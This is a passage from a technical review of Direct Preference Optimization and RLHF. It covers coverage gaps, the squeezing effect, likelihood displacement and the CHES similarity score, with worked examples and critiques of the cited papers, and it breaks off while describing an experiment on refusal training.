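Two papers from 2024 connect the missing information to the difference between DPO and RLHF. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that every policy RLHF can reach by exact optimisation of a best-fitting reward model also minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimise the DPO loss are out of RLHF's reach. Their counterexample has three responses with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and one comparison, which the first response wins. If the trained model gives the first two responses probabilities $a$ and $b$, the loss is $\log(1+(b/a)^\beta)$, which reaches its minimum whenever $b=0$. DPO could therefore end with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9. RLHF could not, because its optimum multiplies each reference probability by a finite number, which leaves the third response at zero.

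The counterexample depends on that exact zero, which a softmax never produces. Xu and colleagues also ran a simulation with eight prompts and eight responses per prompt, where the comparisons covered only some responses. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The explicit reward model also gave high scores to some uncovered responses, but PPO kept their probabilities low, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty.

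They then trained Llama-2-7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels responses for helpfulness and safety. After instruction tuning on a different dataset, the model trained with DPO gave safe responses 55.4 per cent of the time, compared with 99.5 per cent for PPO. Fine-tuning first on safe responses from SafeRLHF, which brings the model's outputs closer to the responses being compared, raised DPO's figure to 71.8 per cent. Some of that gain may not be due to coverage, since the extra stage also trained the model directly to give safe responses.

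The difference was larger on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. A 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2 per cent of problems before preference training and 22.4 per cent after PPO. After DPO it solved none and wrote many meaningless fragments of code. However, PPO received test results for each program the model generated during training, while DPO had only a fixed collection of correct and incorrect programs. PPO therefore had labels for responses outside DPO's data, and the comparison cannot separate this advantage from the effect of the KL penalty.

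Song and colleagues' proof that DPO needs global coverage shows how a small error on covered responses can become a large one elsewhere. Suppose again that the reference model produces only the first two of three responses, and that the trained model's implicit reward for each of these two is too low by 0.01, a mean squared error of 0.0001. With $\beta=0.1$, each one's probability is $e^{-0.1}$, or 0.905, times what it should be. The remaining 9.5 per cent of the probability goes to the third response. Since the reference model gives that response no probability, the KL divergence and the shortfall in the RLHF objective are both infinite.

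RLHF escapes this result only because Song and colleagues assume that the explicit rewards are bounded. If no score exceeds $R'$ in absolute value, the RLHF policy's KL divergence from the reference model is at most $2R'/\beta$. They acknowledge that an explicit reward model with an unlimited score for the third response would fail in the same way, but they defend the assumption by pointing out that developers commonly clip or normalise reward scores, whereas the log-ratio in DPO has no natural limit. The guarantee can still be weak. With $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the bound is 20, and Song and colleagues note that a policy with bounded divergence can still make some responses exponentially more likely than the reference model does.

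### How a model fills the gap

The two policies in the opening example are equally good according to the loss, but actual training still has to end at one of them. The outcome depends on how the model represents responses, and this can make the missing comparisons unnecessary. Suppose two features describe each response and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The first response has features (1, 0), the second (½, ½) and the third (0, 1), and the weights are 1 and 10, so the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. Comparisons between the first two show how much more the second feature is worth, which is enough to work out that the third response is better still. If the reference model gives all three the same probability and $\beta=1$, the optimal policy gives the third about 99 per cent. Both labelled responses become less likely, and this is the right result. (Song and colleagues use this example,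 but print the weights in the reverse order, which would make the third response the worst.)

They confirmed the effect in a simulation with 100 responses and 16 features. The comparisons covered only the first 50 responses, which did not include the best one. DPO and a reinforcement learning method both raised the probability of the best response and lowered the probabilities of the preferred training responses. The comparisons did, however, cover all the features. Such coverage helps only if the features can express the true reward, as a counterexample discussed under misspecification shows.

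When Song and colleagues removed the shared features, so that learning about one response gave no information about another, DPO raised the average probability of responses outside the data, which could be arbitrarily bad. But in a softmax with a separate logit for each response, plain gradient descent from equal probabilities would lower the probability of such responses, so their result must also depend on details of the set-up.

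*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reaches a different conclusion. It states a theorem that if the data do not cover a high-reward response, a step of DPO leaves that response's probability unchanged. The simulations contradict this as a general claim. The discrepancy arises because the proof updates each response's log-ratio as if it could move independently, so a response that appears in no comparison stays the same. But probabilities must sum to one. For example, if the chosen, rejected and unseen responses start with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, multiplying the first by 1.65 and the second by 0.61 brings the total to 1.10. Rescaling the total to one lowers the unseen response's probability to 0.18. In a real language model, shared parameters can also raise or lower it.

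What survives is the weaker point that the loss contains no term for an uncovered response. Pan and colleagues derive a formula that expresses this well. If chosen and rejected responses come independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the policy that minimises the DPO loss satisfies

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

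For a response that occurs in neither distribution, the fraction is zero divided by zero.

Their experiments also support the advice to include good responses in the data. On UltraFeedback prompts, when the rejected responses were always the worst available, replacing low-quality chosen responses with the best available raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 25.8 to 36.5 per cent. When the chosen responses were always the best, the win rate stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 per cent as the quality of the rejected ones varied.

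### Explicit rewards have the same gap

Missing comparisons alone cannot explain why the implicit reward was about three points less accurate than the explicit one in Lin and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar data. An explicit reward model trains on the same pairs with the same loss, so it also learns only differences within pairs. It could give the three responses in the opening example either policy A's rewards or policy B's, with a loss of 0.585 in both cases. If it learned policy B's rewards, exact RLHF with $\beta=0.1$ would produce policy B.

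Both methods also suffer from over-optimisation, in which further training against an imperfect measure makes the actual results worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this for explicit rewards by using one reward model in place of human judges and training another on its labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports consistent over-optimisation in DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, in models from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, even though none of these methods uses an explicit reward model.

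Defenders of the coverage argument can reply that RLHF's second stage applies the KL penalty to the model's own responses, including ones that no pair contains. DPO never samples such responses, so it cannot penalise them. In the opening example, the KL divergence from the reference model is 0.30 for policy A and 1.15 for policy B, so adding even a small KL penalty to the DPO loss would break the tie in favour of policy A. Among all policies with a ten-to-one ratio, the one closest to the reference model gives probabilities of about 0.66 to the chosen response, 0.07 to the rejected one and 0.27 to the unseen one. Its implicit reward is highest for the chosen response.

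Song and colleagues tested this with Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which combines the DPO loss on labelled pairs with a KL penalty on the model's own unlabelled responses. HyPO adds no preference labels, so new judgements can't explain any improvement. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit summaries, HyPO reduced the KL divergence from 69.0 to 49.0 and raised the win rate from 44.4 to 50.5 per cent. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate was 30.7 per cent with HyPO and 28.4 per cent with DPO. Penalising unlabelled responses seems to improve what the model writes.

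But the reply concerns the policy that RLHF produces, while Lin and colleagues measured the accuracy of explicit reward models before any reinforcement learning, so sampling and KL penalties had no effect on those scores. HyPO also had a lower win rate than PPO on the summaries, and Song and colleagues suggest that explicit rewards may generalise better. If so, the reason must be how the two kinds of model generalise from the same comparisons to new responses.

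## The view that pushing down rejected responses moves probability elsewhere

Many different models fit the same comparisons equally well, and training reaches one of them through a long series of small updates. Each update pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. According to the second explanation of DPO's failures, the downward push comes to dominate training and moves probability to responses that nobody judged. Two papers from 2024 developed this idea, but they differ on which responses gain probability.

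### Gradients measured in probability

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, start from the loss on a single pair. Let $p_w$ and $p_l$ be the probabilities that the model in training gives the chosen and rejected responses, and let $m$ be the margin. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the two probabilities are

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial p_w}=-\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}{p_w},\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial p_l}=+\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}{p_l}$$

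The loss's derivative with respect to the rejected response's probability, $p_l$, is $p_w/p_l$ times as large as its derivative with respect to the chosen response's probability, $p_w$, and has the opposite sign. If the chosen response is 100 times as likely as the rejected one, the loss is 100 times as sensitive to the rejected response's probability as to the chosen response's. This imbalance grows as training raises the ratio $p_w/p_l$. When $p_l$ approaches zero and $\beta$ is below one, the chosen response's derivative shrinks like $p_l^{\beta}$ and the rejected response's derivative grows like $p_l^{\beta-1}$. With $\beta=0.1$, if $p_l$ falls by a factor of ten billion, the chosen response's derivative shrinks by a factor of 10 and the rejected response's grows by a factor of a billion.

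Yan and colleagues draw three conclusions, the "3D-properties" of their title. First, the rejected response's likelihood drops drastically. Second, training then degrades into suppressing rejected responses and stops steering the chosen ones. Third, probability disperses from both responses in the pair to unseen ones. They infer this third property rather than derive it. Chosen and rejected responses often share tokens and patterns, so the chosen response's likelihood will probably fall too. Because probabilities add up to one, whatever the pair loses must "randomly disperse" among the other responses.

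A toy model with 4 prompts and 10 possible responses illustrates this. A three-layer network takes the prompt's number as input and outputs a probability for each response. Four responses serve as chosen, four as rejected, and the other two appear in no pair. In the main run, the eight paired responses start at 0.12 each, which leaves 0.02 for each unseen one. The chosen responses gain probability early in training, but later they decline along with the rejected ones, and the unseen responses gain.

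The starting probabilities also represent different sources of data. A response that the model itself might have written ("on-policy") starts at 0.12, and one from elsewhere ("off-policy") starts at 0.02. When both responses in the pair were on-policy, the probability of the best response peaked at about 0.6, and little probability moved to the unseen responses. The proposed explanation is that a rejected response that starts with a higher probability takes longer to reach the region where its derivative explodes.

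The tests on real models used mathematics problems and Baichuan2, a family of Chinese and English language models. For on-policy pairs, GPT-4 picked the best and worst of eight answers written by the 33-billion-parameter Baichuan2. Off-policy chosen answers were the dataset's own solutions, and off-policy rejected answers came from a weaker model, Qwen. The table gives the results for the 33-billion-parameter model after one pass through the data. Before DPO, GPT-4 gave full marks to 44.5 per cent of the model's answers.

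| Source of chosen answer | Source of rejected answer | Full marks after DPO | Change in chosen log-probability per token | Change in rejected log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2 | Baichuan2 | 47.5% | −0.003 | −0.004 |
| Dataset | Baichuan2 | 44.2% | +0.158 | −0.073 |
| Baichuan2 | Qwen | 44.5% | +0.002 | −0.313 |
| Dataset | Qwen | 46.6% | +0.057 | −0.078 |

Yan and colleagues point out that the fully on-policy run was the most accurate and also lowered the probability of the rejected answers least. The rest of the table fits their theory badly. The chosen answers became less likely in that run but more likely in all three runs with outside data, where dispersion should have been worse. Among those three runs, a steeper fall in the rejected answers did not go with lower accuracy, since the least accurate run had the smallest fall. The 13-billion-parameter model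 showed the same pattern of rises and falls.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, work with parameters instead. They ask how one update on a training example $x_u$ changes the model's predictions for another example $x_o$. For a response of one token, the answer is approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x_o)\approx-\eta\;A(x_o)\,K(x_o,x_u)\,G(x_u)$$

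where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The vector $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits on the training example, and it gives the direction and strength of the push. The matrix $K$, the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures how far a parameter change that moves the logits for $x_u$ also moves those for $x_o$. It acts as the model's own measure of similarity between the two. The matrix $A$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities and keeps the total probability at one.

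DPO contributes two such terms, an upward push from the chosen response and a downward push from the rejected one, both weighted by $\beta\sigma(-m)$. In a longer response, each token's context is the prompt and all the tokens before it, and the influences add up over positions. The analysis assumes that the relative influence of one example on the others stays fairly stable during training. Evaluating $K$ for a language model takes too much compute, so Ren and Sutherland checked this assumption indirectly, using a lower bound calculated from observed changes in probability.

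The squeezing effect comes from the downward push. Suppose the hidden representation is fixed and an update pushes down only token $y$, with effective step size $s$. The logit of $y$ falls by $s(1-p_y)$, and the logit of every other token $i$ rises by $s\,p_i$, in proportion to its current probability. The table applies one update with $s=1$ to a vocabulary of four tokens.

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
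|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0.957 | 0.886 |
| B | 0.060 | 0.028 | 0.069 |
| C | 0.030 | 0.013 | 0.034 |
| D | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

Pushing down the unlikely token D frees less than 0.01 of probability, but A gains almost 0.06 because B and C lose more than half of their probability. Pushing down A, the most likely token, raises the probability of all the others.

Ren and Sutherland prove that two parts of this pattern hold for any starting distribution. The target's probability always falls, and that of the most likely other token always rises. What happens to the remaining tokens depends on the distribution. If it is flat, all the non-target tokens gain equally. If it has a sharp peak, the remaining tokens tend to lose probability, and they lose more when the target was already unlikely. In a simulation with 50 classes, pushing down a class with a probability of about $10^{-5}$ lowered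 even the classes that had been nearly as likely as the top one.

These conditions are common in DPO. The rejected responses in a fixed dataset usually come from people or other models, so they contain tokens to which the model being trained assigns low probability. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses before DPO has also concentrated the model's probability on fewer tokens. The mechanism requires only a softmax and an update that lowers a response's probability, so it is not specific to DPO. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to Group Relative Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning method, and uses the simplified model to derive a score that identifies harmful tokens before an update.

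To look for squeezing in language models, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of the training pair and many other responses, including ChatGPT's rewordings of both responses, answers to other questions, random English sentences and shuffled words. Nearly all of these, including the chosen responses, became less likely as DPO went on. Rewordings of chosen responses fell more slowly than rewordings of rejected ones, although neither had appeared in training. The average implicit reward, which is measured relative to the starting model, therefore still favoured the rewordings of chosen responses.

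They found that the missing probability had moved to the model's most likely next tokens. At each position in a chosen response, they gave the model the preceding tokens and recorded the log-probability of the most likely next token. The sum of these values rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes of DPO. In supervised fine-tuning, by comparison, the log-probability of the chosen responses themselves rose from −130 to −90. The rise under DPO shows that the model became much more certain of its most likely next tokens along the text of the chosen responses. The sum is not the log-probability of any response, because the most likely token at one position may differ from the token the model is given there when it predicts the next one.

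In one further experiment, ten passes of supervised fine-tuning before DPO made the probabilities of the other responses fall faster during DPO than one pass or none did, as the theory predicts for a sharper distribution. In another, Ren and Sutherland included the rejected responses in the fine-tuning stage, so that DPO would no longer push down unlikely text. The probabilities of the other responses then fell more slowly, and the outputs that were already most likely gained less. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred this model's answers to the ordinary model's in 69 per cent of comparisons, and Claude did in 60 per cent. Before DPO, both judges had slightly preferred the ordinary model. This is the best evidence that the starting probability of rejected responses affects the outcome, though the extra fine-tuning also taught the model more about how acceptable answers look.

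### Squeezing and curvature

A more recent paper traces squeezing to the curvature of the loss. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, keep the fixed hidden representation and follow the residual $g=p-e_y$, the difference between the model's probabilities and a distribution that puts everything on token $y$. The curvature of the loss $-\log p_y$ with respect to the logits is the matrix $H=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}$. If $\lambda_k$ is the curvature along its $k$-th principal direction and $e_k$ is the residual's component in that direction, one update gives

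$$e_k\;\to\;(1-\eta\mu\lambda_k)\,e_k$$

up to terms of order $\eta^2$, where $\mu$ is the squared length of the hidden representation. An upward push has a positive $\eta$ and shrinks the residual. A downward push amounts to a negative $\eta$, so the residual grows, and it grows fastest where the curvature is highest. With the four tokens above, the direction of highest curvature trades A's probability mainly against B's and, to a smaller extent, C's. Growth along that direction is the squeezing in the table.

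Luo and colleagues call this the root cause of squeezing. But $H$ depends only on the probabilities, so it is more accurately a second description of the same softmax dynamics, extended from the two tokens in the earlier proof to every token at once. It also suggests a practical remedy, sharpness-aware training, which adjusts each update according to the curvature. In tests of GPT-2 on answers to web questions and Pythia-2.8B on Reddit summaries, Luo and colleagues report that this training kept the probability of the model's most confident response from rising and made the chosen responses more likely.

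They also wrongly treat "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" as two names for one phenomenon. Squeezing is a rise in the probability of the model's most likely output, while displacement is a fall in the probability of the chosen response. The most likely output can gain probability while the chosen response does too, and the two may even be the same. The analysis cannot connect squeezing to displacement because it treats the upward push on the chosen response and the downward push on the rejected one as separate updates.

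### Both pushes at once

DPO always pushes the preferred response up and the rejected response down at the same time. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that their proof covers only the downward push, and that the upward push cancels its influence when the two responses have the same context.

Take one context in which the chosen response is the token $w$ and the rejected response is the token $l$, and suppose training can adjust every logit freely. The softmax divides both probabilities by the same sum, so $\log p_w-\log p_l=z_w-z_l$, where $z$ stands for a logit. The DPO loss therefore depends on two logits only:

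$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial z_w}=-\beta\sigma(-m),\qquad\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial z_l}=+\beta\sigma(-m),\qquad\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial z_i}=0\ \text{ for every other token}$$

A gradient step raises $z_w$ by some amount $\delta$, lowers $z_l$ by the same amount and leaves the other logits alone. The chosen token's new probability is

$$p_w'=\frac{p_w\,e^{\delta}}{1+p_w(e^{\delta}-1)-p_l(1-e^{-\delta})}$$

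The denominator is always smaller than $e^{\delta}$, so the chosen token gains probability whatever the size of the step. The probabilities of the remaining, unseen tokens are all divided by the same number, so their ratios don't change. As a group, these tokens gain probability if $p_l$ is more than $e^{\delta}$ times $p_w$, and lose it if $p_l$ is less than that. Any gain comes from the rejected token, since the chosen token's probability always rises.

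With the four tokens above, let B be the chosen token and D the rejected one. The downward push on D is as strong as before, but there is now an equal upward push on B, which makes $\delta=1$. B rises from 0.06 to 0.15, D falls from 0.010 to 0.003, and the favourite, A, falls from 0.90 to 0.82, whereas it gained probability when only D was pushed.

Real responses have many tokens, and any opening tokens that the two responses share drop out of the loss because their contexts are also identical. The derivation above applies at the first token where the responses differ. After that token, their contexts differ, so nothing opposes the downward push on the rejected response's later tokens. Squeezing can then happen, but only in contexts that contain rejected text. If every context had its own free logits, this squeezing would not affect the chosen response, which would still become more likely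 at every step.

When the contexts differ, the downward push is therefore unopposed, and its effects reach the chosen response through shared parameters. Shared parameters can also lower a chosen token's probability within a single context, because an update changes the hidden representation and therefore the logits of all tokens. In Razin and colleagues' one-token experiments, the chosen token became less likely even though both responses answered the same prompt. An unopposed downward push cannot explain that result. Razin and colleagues attribute such falls to the similarity of the paired responses.

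The derivation is also a problem for the first two 3D-properties. A derivative with respect to a probability describes what would happen if training could change that probability directly, but an optimiser changes parameters. Multiplying each of Yan and colleagues' derivatives by its own probability gives the derivative with respect to the log-probability, which is $-\beta\sigma(-m)$ for the chosen response and $+\beta\sigma(-m)$ for the rejected one. These are equal and opposite throughout training. The ratio explodes because the original derivatives are taken per unit of probability, and such a derivative is bound to be enormous when a response has a probability of $10^{-40}$. The common weight $\sigma(-m)$ shrinks as the margin grows, so the push on the rejected response fades along with the push on the chosen one.

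Yan and colleagues concede part of this in an appendix, where they find that the gradients on individual tokens' logits are of the same scale for chosen and rejected responses. They maintain that the 3D-properties still matter once the effects build up over a whole sequence, but do not show how. Their toy model doesn't establish this either. If each prompt had its own logits, the probabilities of the chosen responses in that experiment would have risen towards one, so their late decline must come from the layers that the prompts share.

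Their contrast with explicit reward models has the same flaw. They differentiate the explicit model's loss with respect to the two rewards, find equal and opposite gradients, and conclude that explicit rewards do not have the 3D-properties. But the gradients of the DPO loss with respect to the two implicit rewards are also equal and opposite. In their experiments, an explicit reward model's accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF pairs was more stable during training than that of a DPO model trained on the same data, but the gradient ratio does not explain this difference.

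A weaker imbalance remains after the change of unit. Once the two responses are in different contexts, the push on a token's own logit is proportional to one minus its probability. If the model already gives a chosen token 0.99 and a rejected token 0.001, the factors are 0.01 and 0.999. Once a model has learned the chosen responses, its updates therefore mostly push rejected tokens down, as in the second 3D-property, although the pushes do not tend to infinity. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) describes the same situation in models that process images and text. It attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses on which the loss is already small but which still contribute a disproportionately large part of the gradient.

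### Scattered or concentrated

If the probability taken from rejected responses disperses at random, the gains should be spread over many unseen responses, but if it is squeezed, they should go to the responses the model already favoured.

The toy model cannot distinguish the two because it has only two unseen responses. The argument that the pair's lost probability must go somewhere is also weak outside the toy model. If two real responses each have a probability of $10^{-40}$, driving both to zero frees almost no probability. A model's output changes noticeably only when training changes the probabilities of tokens that many responses share, and squeezing is a claim about tokens.

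Direct measurements favour the view that probability concentrates on the tokens the model already prefers, rather than dispersing. Ren and Sutherland found that these tokens gained probability while almost everything else they tracked lost it. Yan and colleagues recorded only the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers in their real models, so they did not measure dispersion there. Ren and Sutherland's evidence is limited to models of at most 2.8 billion parameters and to contexts taken from chosen responses. Some of it also comes from models trained for eight passes through the data, whereas Yan and colleagues describe one pass as typical.

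The one-token experiments described earlier are exceptions, however. The chosen token was also the model's most likely token, so squeezing should have protected it, but it lost nearly all its probability. In one case the probability went to close variants, and in the other it went partly to the opposite answer.

The two accounts partly overlap. A response can be absent from the training data and still be the one the model is most likely to write, so a gain in its probability is both dispersion, in the sense of leaving the pair, and squeezing. The accounts disagree over whether probability moves "randomly", which matters for the implicit reward. Random gains would add noise to the rewards of unseen responses, whereas squeezing would bias them towards text the model was already likely to write, because tokens that were already likely would add positive terms to the sum whatever the quality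 of the text. At $\beta=0.1$, a gain of 50 in log-probability adds 5 to the reward, and the Bradley-Terry model gives a response with a lead of 5 a 99 per cent probability of being preferred. None of these papers tests whether implicit rewards make more mistakes in favour of such text.

The downward push may also do some good. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) examines the two halves of the DPO loss separately and finds that the upward push has most of the effect on familiar data. Late in training, the downward push also helps shape the model's behaviour on data from outside the training distribution, which the paper suggests may be one reason DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning.

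The Baichuan2 results only partly fit the squeezing account, which predicts less trouble when rejected responses come from the model itself. With the 13-billion-parameter model, the two runs with rejected answers from Baichuan2 were the most accurate. With the 33-billion-parameter model, one of those runs was the most accurate, but the other, which took its chosen answers from the dataset, was the least accurate. At both sizes, the chosen answers became less likely only when both the chosen and rejected answers came from Baichuan2. The length of training could be part of the reason. In Ren and Sutherland's runs, the probability of the chosen responses often rose before it fell, and one pass of training may have ended during that rise in the runs with outside data. Another possibility is that two answers by the same model to the same problem have more in common than answers from different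 sources, so lowering the probability of one also lowers that of the other.

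## The view that similar chosen and rejected responses drag each other down

If two responses are similar enough, a model may be unable to make one less likely without also lowering the other. Several papers in 2024 attributed likelihood displacement to such pairs, and Razin and colleagues developed the idea furthest. Their explanation depends on how the hidden representation changes, whereas the analysis behind the squeezing effect holds it fixed.

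### One prompt and one token

In the one-token experiments by Razin and colleagues, each prompt contained a statement and a question about whether the model would say it. They first fine-tuned the model briefly on one-word answers, then ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt with one chosen token and one rejected token. They repeated the DPO run with ten prompts for each pair of tokens, on OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, and discarded any run in which the loss ever rose.

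For every pair, the chosen token's probability fell by at least 0.21 at some point in training. When the two tokens had opposite meanings, such as "Yes" and "No", most of the gain in probability went to variants of the chosen token. Tokens with a different or opposite meaning also gained when the two were close in meaning. For example, training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" raised the probability of "Yes", and training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" over "Yes" raised the probabilities of "Maybe", "No" and "Never".

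Earlier papers attributed displacement to the fine-tuning stage before DPO, limited model capacity, interference between many training examples, or responses of several tokens. None of these is necessary for displacement to occur. In Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, DPO on a single example with one-token answers lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.94 to 0.10 without any fine-tuning beforehand.

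They may still make displacement worse. Razin and colleagues prove that adding a second training example can lower the probability of the first example's chosen token, even when the two examples do not contradict each other. Training on the second example raises the probability of its own chosen token on the first prompt too, at the expense of other tokens. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that one DPO step on one pair raised the probability of the chosen response and of rewordings of it, and suggests that this spillover between responses could contribute to displacement.

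Each reported drop is the largest fall in the chosen token's probability between any two steps of training, so it can follow an earlier rise. For four of the six combinations of model and tokens, the chosen token was more likely after 100 steps than before training. When Gemma-2B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.65 to 0.44 during training but ended about 0.84 above its starting point. The paper defines displacement by comparing the model before and after training, so those four runs did not end in displacement.

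The rise of "Yes" in OLMo-1B was also brief. After 5 steps, the model favoured this opposite answer, which had gained 0.40 on average. After 25 steps, "Yes" was no longer among the biggest gainers, and the model had settled on a different spelling of the right answer, "no" with a leading space, which had gained 0.90.

### How moving the representation lowers the chosen token

To explain these falls, Razin and colleagues analyse gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They also assume that training can change each context's hidden representation freely, as if it were a parameter like the unembeddings, and leave out the layers that compute it.

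Let $h$ be the prompt's hidden representation and $u_i$ the unembedding of token $i$. The difference between the logits of the chosen token $w$ and the rejected token $l$ is $\langle u_w-u_l,\,h\rangle$, so the quickest way to widen the margin by moving $h$ is to move it in the direction $u_w-u_l$. This changes every other token's logit as well, by an amount proportional to $\langle u_i,\,u_w-u_l\rangle$. With $\bar u=\sum_i p_iu_i$ for the average unembedding, weighted by probability, the chosen token's log-probability changes at a rate proportional to

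$$\langle u_w-\bar u,\;u_w-u_l\rangle+(1-p_w+p_l)\,\|h\|^2$$

The first term comes from moving the hidden representation. It is negative when the chosen token's logit rises by less than the average logit does. This is more likely when $u_w$ and $u_l$ point in similar directions, because the step away from $u_l$ then cancels much of the step towards $u_w$. The second term comes from moving the unembeddings and is never negative, so displacement cannot occur here if the hidden representation is fixed. This agrees with the free-logit derivation given for the squeezing effect.

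A two-dimensional example shows how "Yes" can gain. Suppose the first coordinate of the unembeddings runs from denial to agreement, and "Never" is a stronger denial than "No". The direction $u_w-u_l$ is then $(-1,1)-(-2,1)=(1,0)$, which points away from "Never" and straight towards "Yes". The table shows one step of length 0.5 in that direction, with the unembeddings held fixed and $\beta=0.1$. (The starting probabilities require a fixed bias in each logit, which has no effect on the changes.)

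| Token | Unembedding | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (−1, 1) | −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.068 |
| Never (rejected) | (−2, 1) | −1.0 | 0.20 | 0.06 | −0.118 |
| Yes (unseen) | (2, 1) | +1.0 | 0.30 | 0.68 | +0.082 |

"No" was 2.5 times as likely as "Never" and is now 4.1 times as likely, so the margin has grown and the loss has fallen. But "No" has lost half its probability. The implicit reward ranks the training pair correctly and puts the opposite answer above both, so in this case displacement and a wrong ranking of an unseen response come from the same step. (The group took up ranking errors directly in later work.)

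If the unembeddings also move, the outcome depends on the length of $h$. At the start, "No" loses log-probability at a rate of 0.7 as the representation moves and gains it at a rate of $0.7\|h\|^2$ as the unembeddings move, so it falls only if $h$ is shorter than 1. The assumption of free representations matters most here, because the hidden representation in a real network moves through changes to the weights in many layers and may not move at the speed the theory assumes.

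The theory explains why an opposite answer can gain probability, but it does not predict well when this will happen. Razin and colleagues split $u_w-u_l$ into a part along $u_w$ and a part at right angles to it, and argue that a long right-angled part lets unrelated or opposite tokens gain probability. The right-angled part was longer than the part along $u_w$ for all six combinations, including those where only variants of the chosen token gained probability. In Llama-3-8B, its length was 0.71 both for "Yes" over "No", which was harmless, and for "Sure" over "Yes", which was harmful. The part along $u_w$ was shorter in the harmless case (0.49 against 0.67), although the argument would suggest the opposite.

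### A similarity score for whole responses

In a longer response, every position has its own context and hidden representation, but all positions share the unembeddings. Lowering the probability of a token in the rejected response changes those unembeddings, which also changes the logits along the chosen response. The effect is proportional to the inner product of the hidden representations at the two positions. The full formula sums these inner products over all pairs of positions, each weighted by a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the tokens and the model's predictions.

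On average over 69 per cent of the coefficients were positive in the models and datasets that Razin and colleagues examined. They therefore set all of them to one, which gives the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y_w,y_l)=\langle S_w,S_l\rangle-\|S_w\|^2,\qquad S_w=\sum_k h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}},\quad S_l=\sum_k h_{x,\,y_{l,<k}}$$

$S_w$ and $S_l$ are the sums of the hidden representations along the chosen and rejected responses. Their inner product estimates how much the downward push on the rejected response carries over to the chosen one. The squared length of $S_w$ estimates how much the upward pushes at different positions of the chosen response reinforce one another. The score is the inner product minus this squared length. If $S_w=(3,0)$ and $S_l=(4,2)$, the score is $12-9=3$, and the theory predicts that the pair will contribute to displacement. If $S_l$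 is $(1,2)$ instead, the score is $3-9=-6$.

Response length strongly affects the score. If every hidden representation were the same unit vector, a chosen response of $n_w$ tokens and a rejected one of $n_l$ tokens would score $n_w(n_l-n_w)$. A chosen response of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 150 would score 5,000, and swapping their roles would give −7,500. Real representations differ, but over 99 per cent of the inner products between chosen and rejected responses were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. A length-normalised version of CHES averages each response's hidden representations instead of summing them.

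Razin and colleagues tested the ordinary CHES score on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of human comparisons. They ranked the pairs by score, took groups of 512 from the bottom, the top and three points in between, and trained a model on each group separately for one pass. Chosen responses lost more log-probability in groups with higher scores, without exception on UltraFeedback, and gained log-probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The researchers repeated the experiment with two other measures of similarity, the edit distance between the responses and the inner product of their last hidden representations. Neither predicted displacement, and the chosen responses became more likely under almost every grouping.

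So the score does find the pairs that cause trouble, but it may do so partly through length. High-scoring pairs tended to have longer rejected responses. One of Llama-3-8B's lowest-scoring pairs matched a 508-token recipe for crab bisque with a 16-token reply that contained no recipe, a difference so plain that the pair is a poor test of subtle similarity. The comparison did not include an obvious, simpler measure, the difference in length between the two responses.

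### Refusals that became compliance

The same paper's last experiment concerns safety training. Razin and colleagues took unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark, and had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two responses to every request. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. A refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal, and a reward model chose between responses of the same kind. Since both models already refused most requests, over 70 per cent of the pairs contained two refusals.

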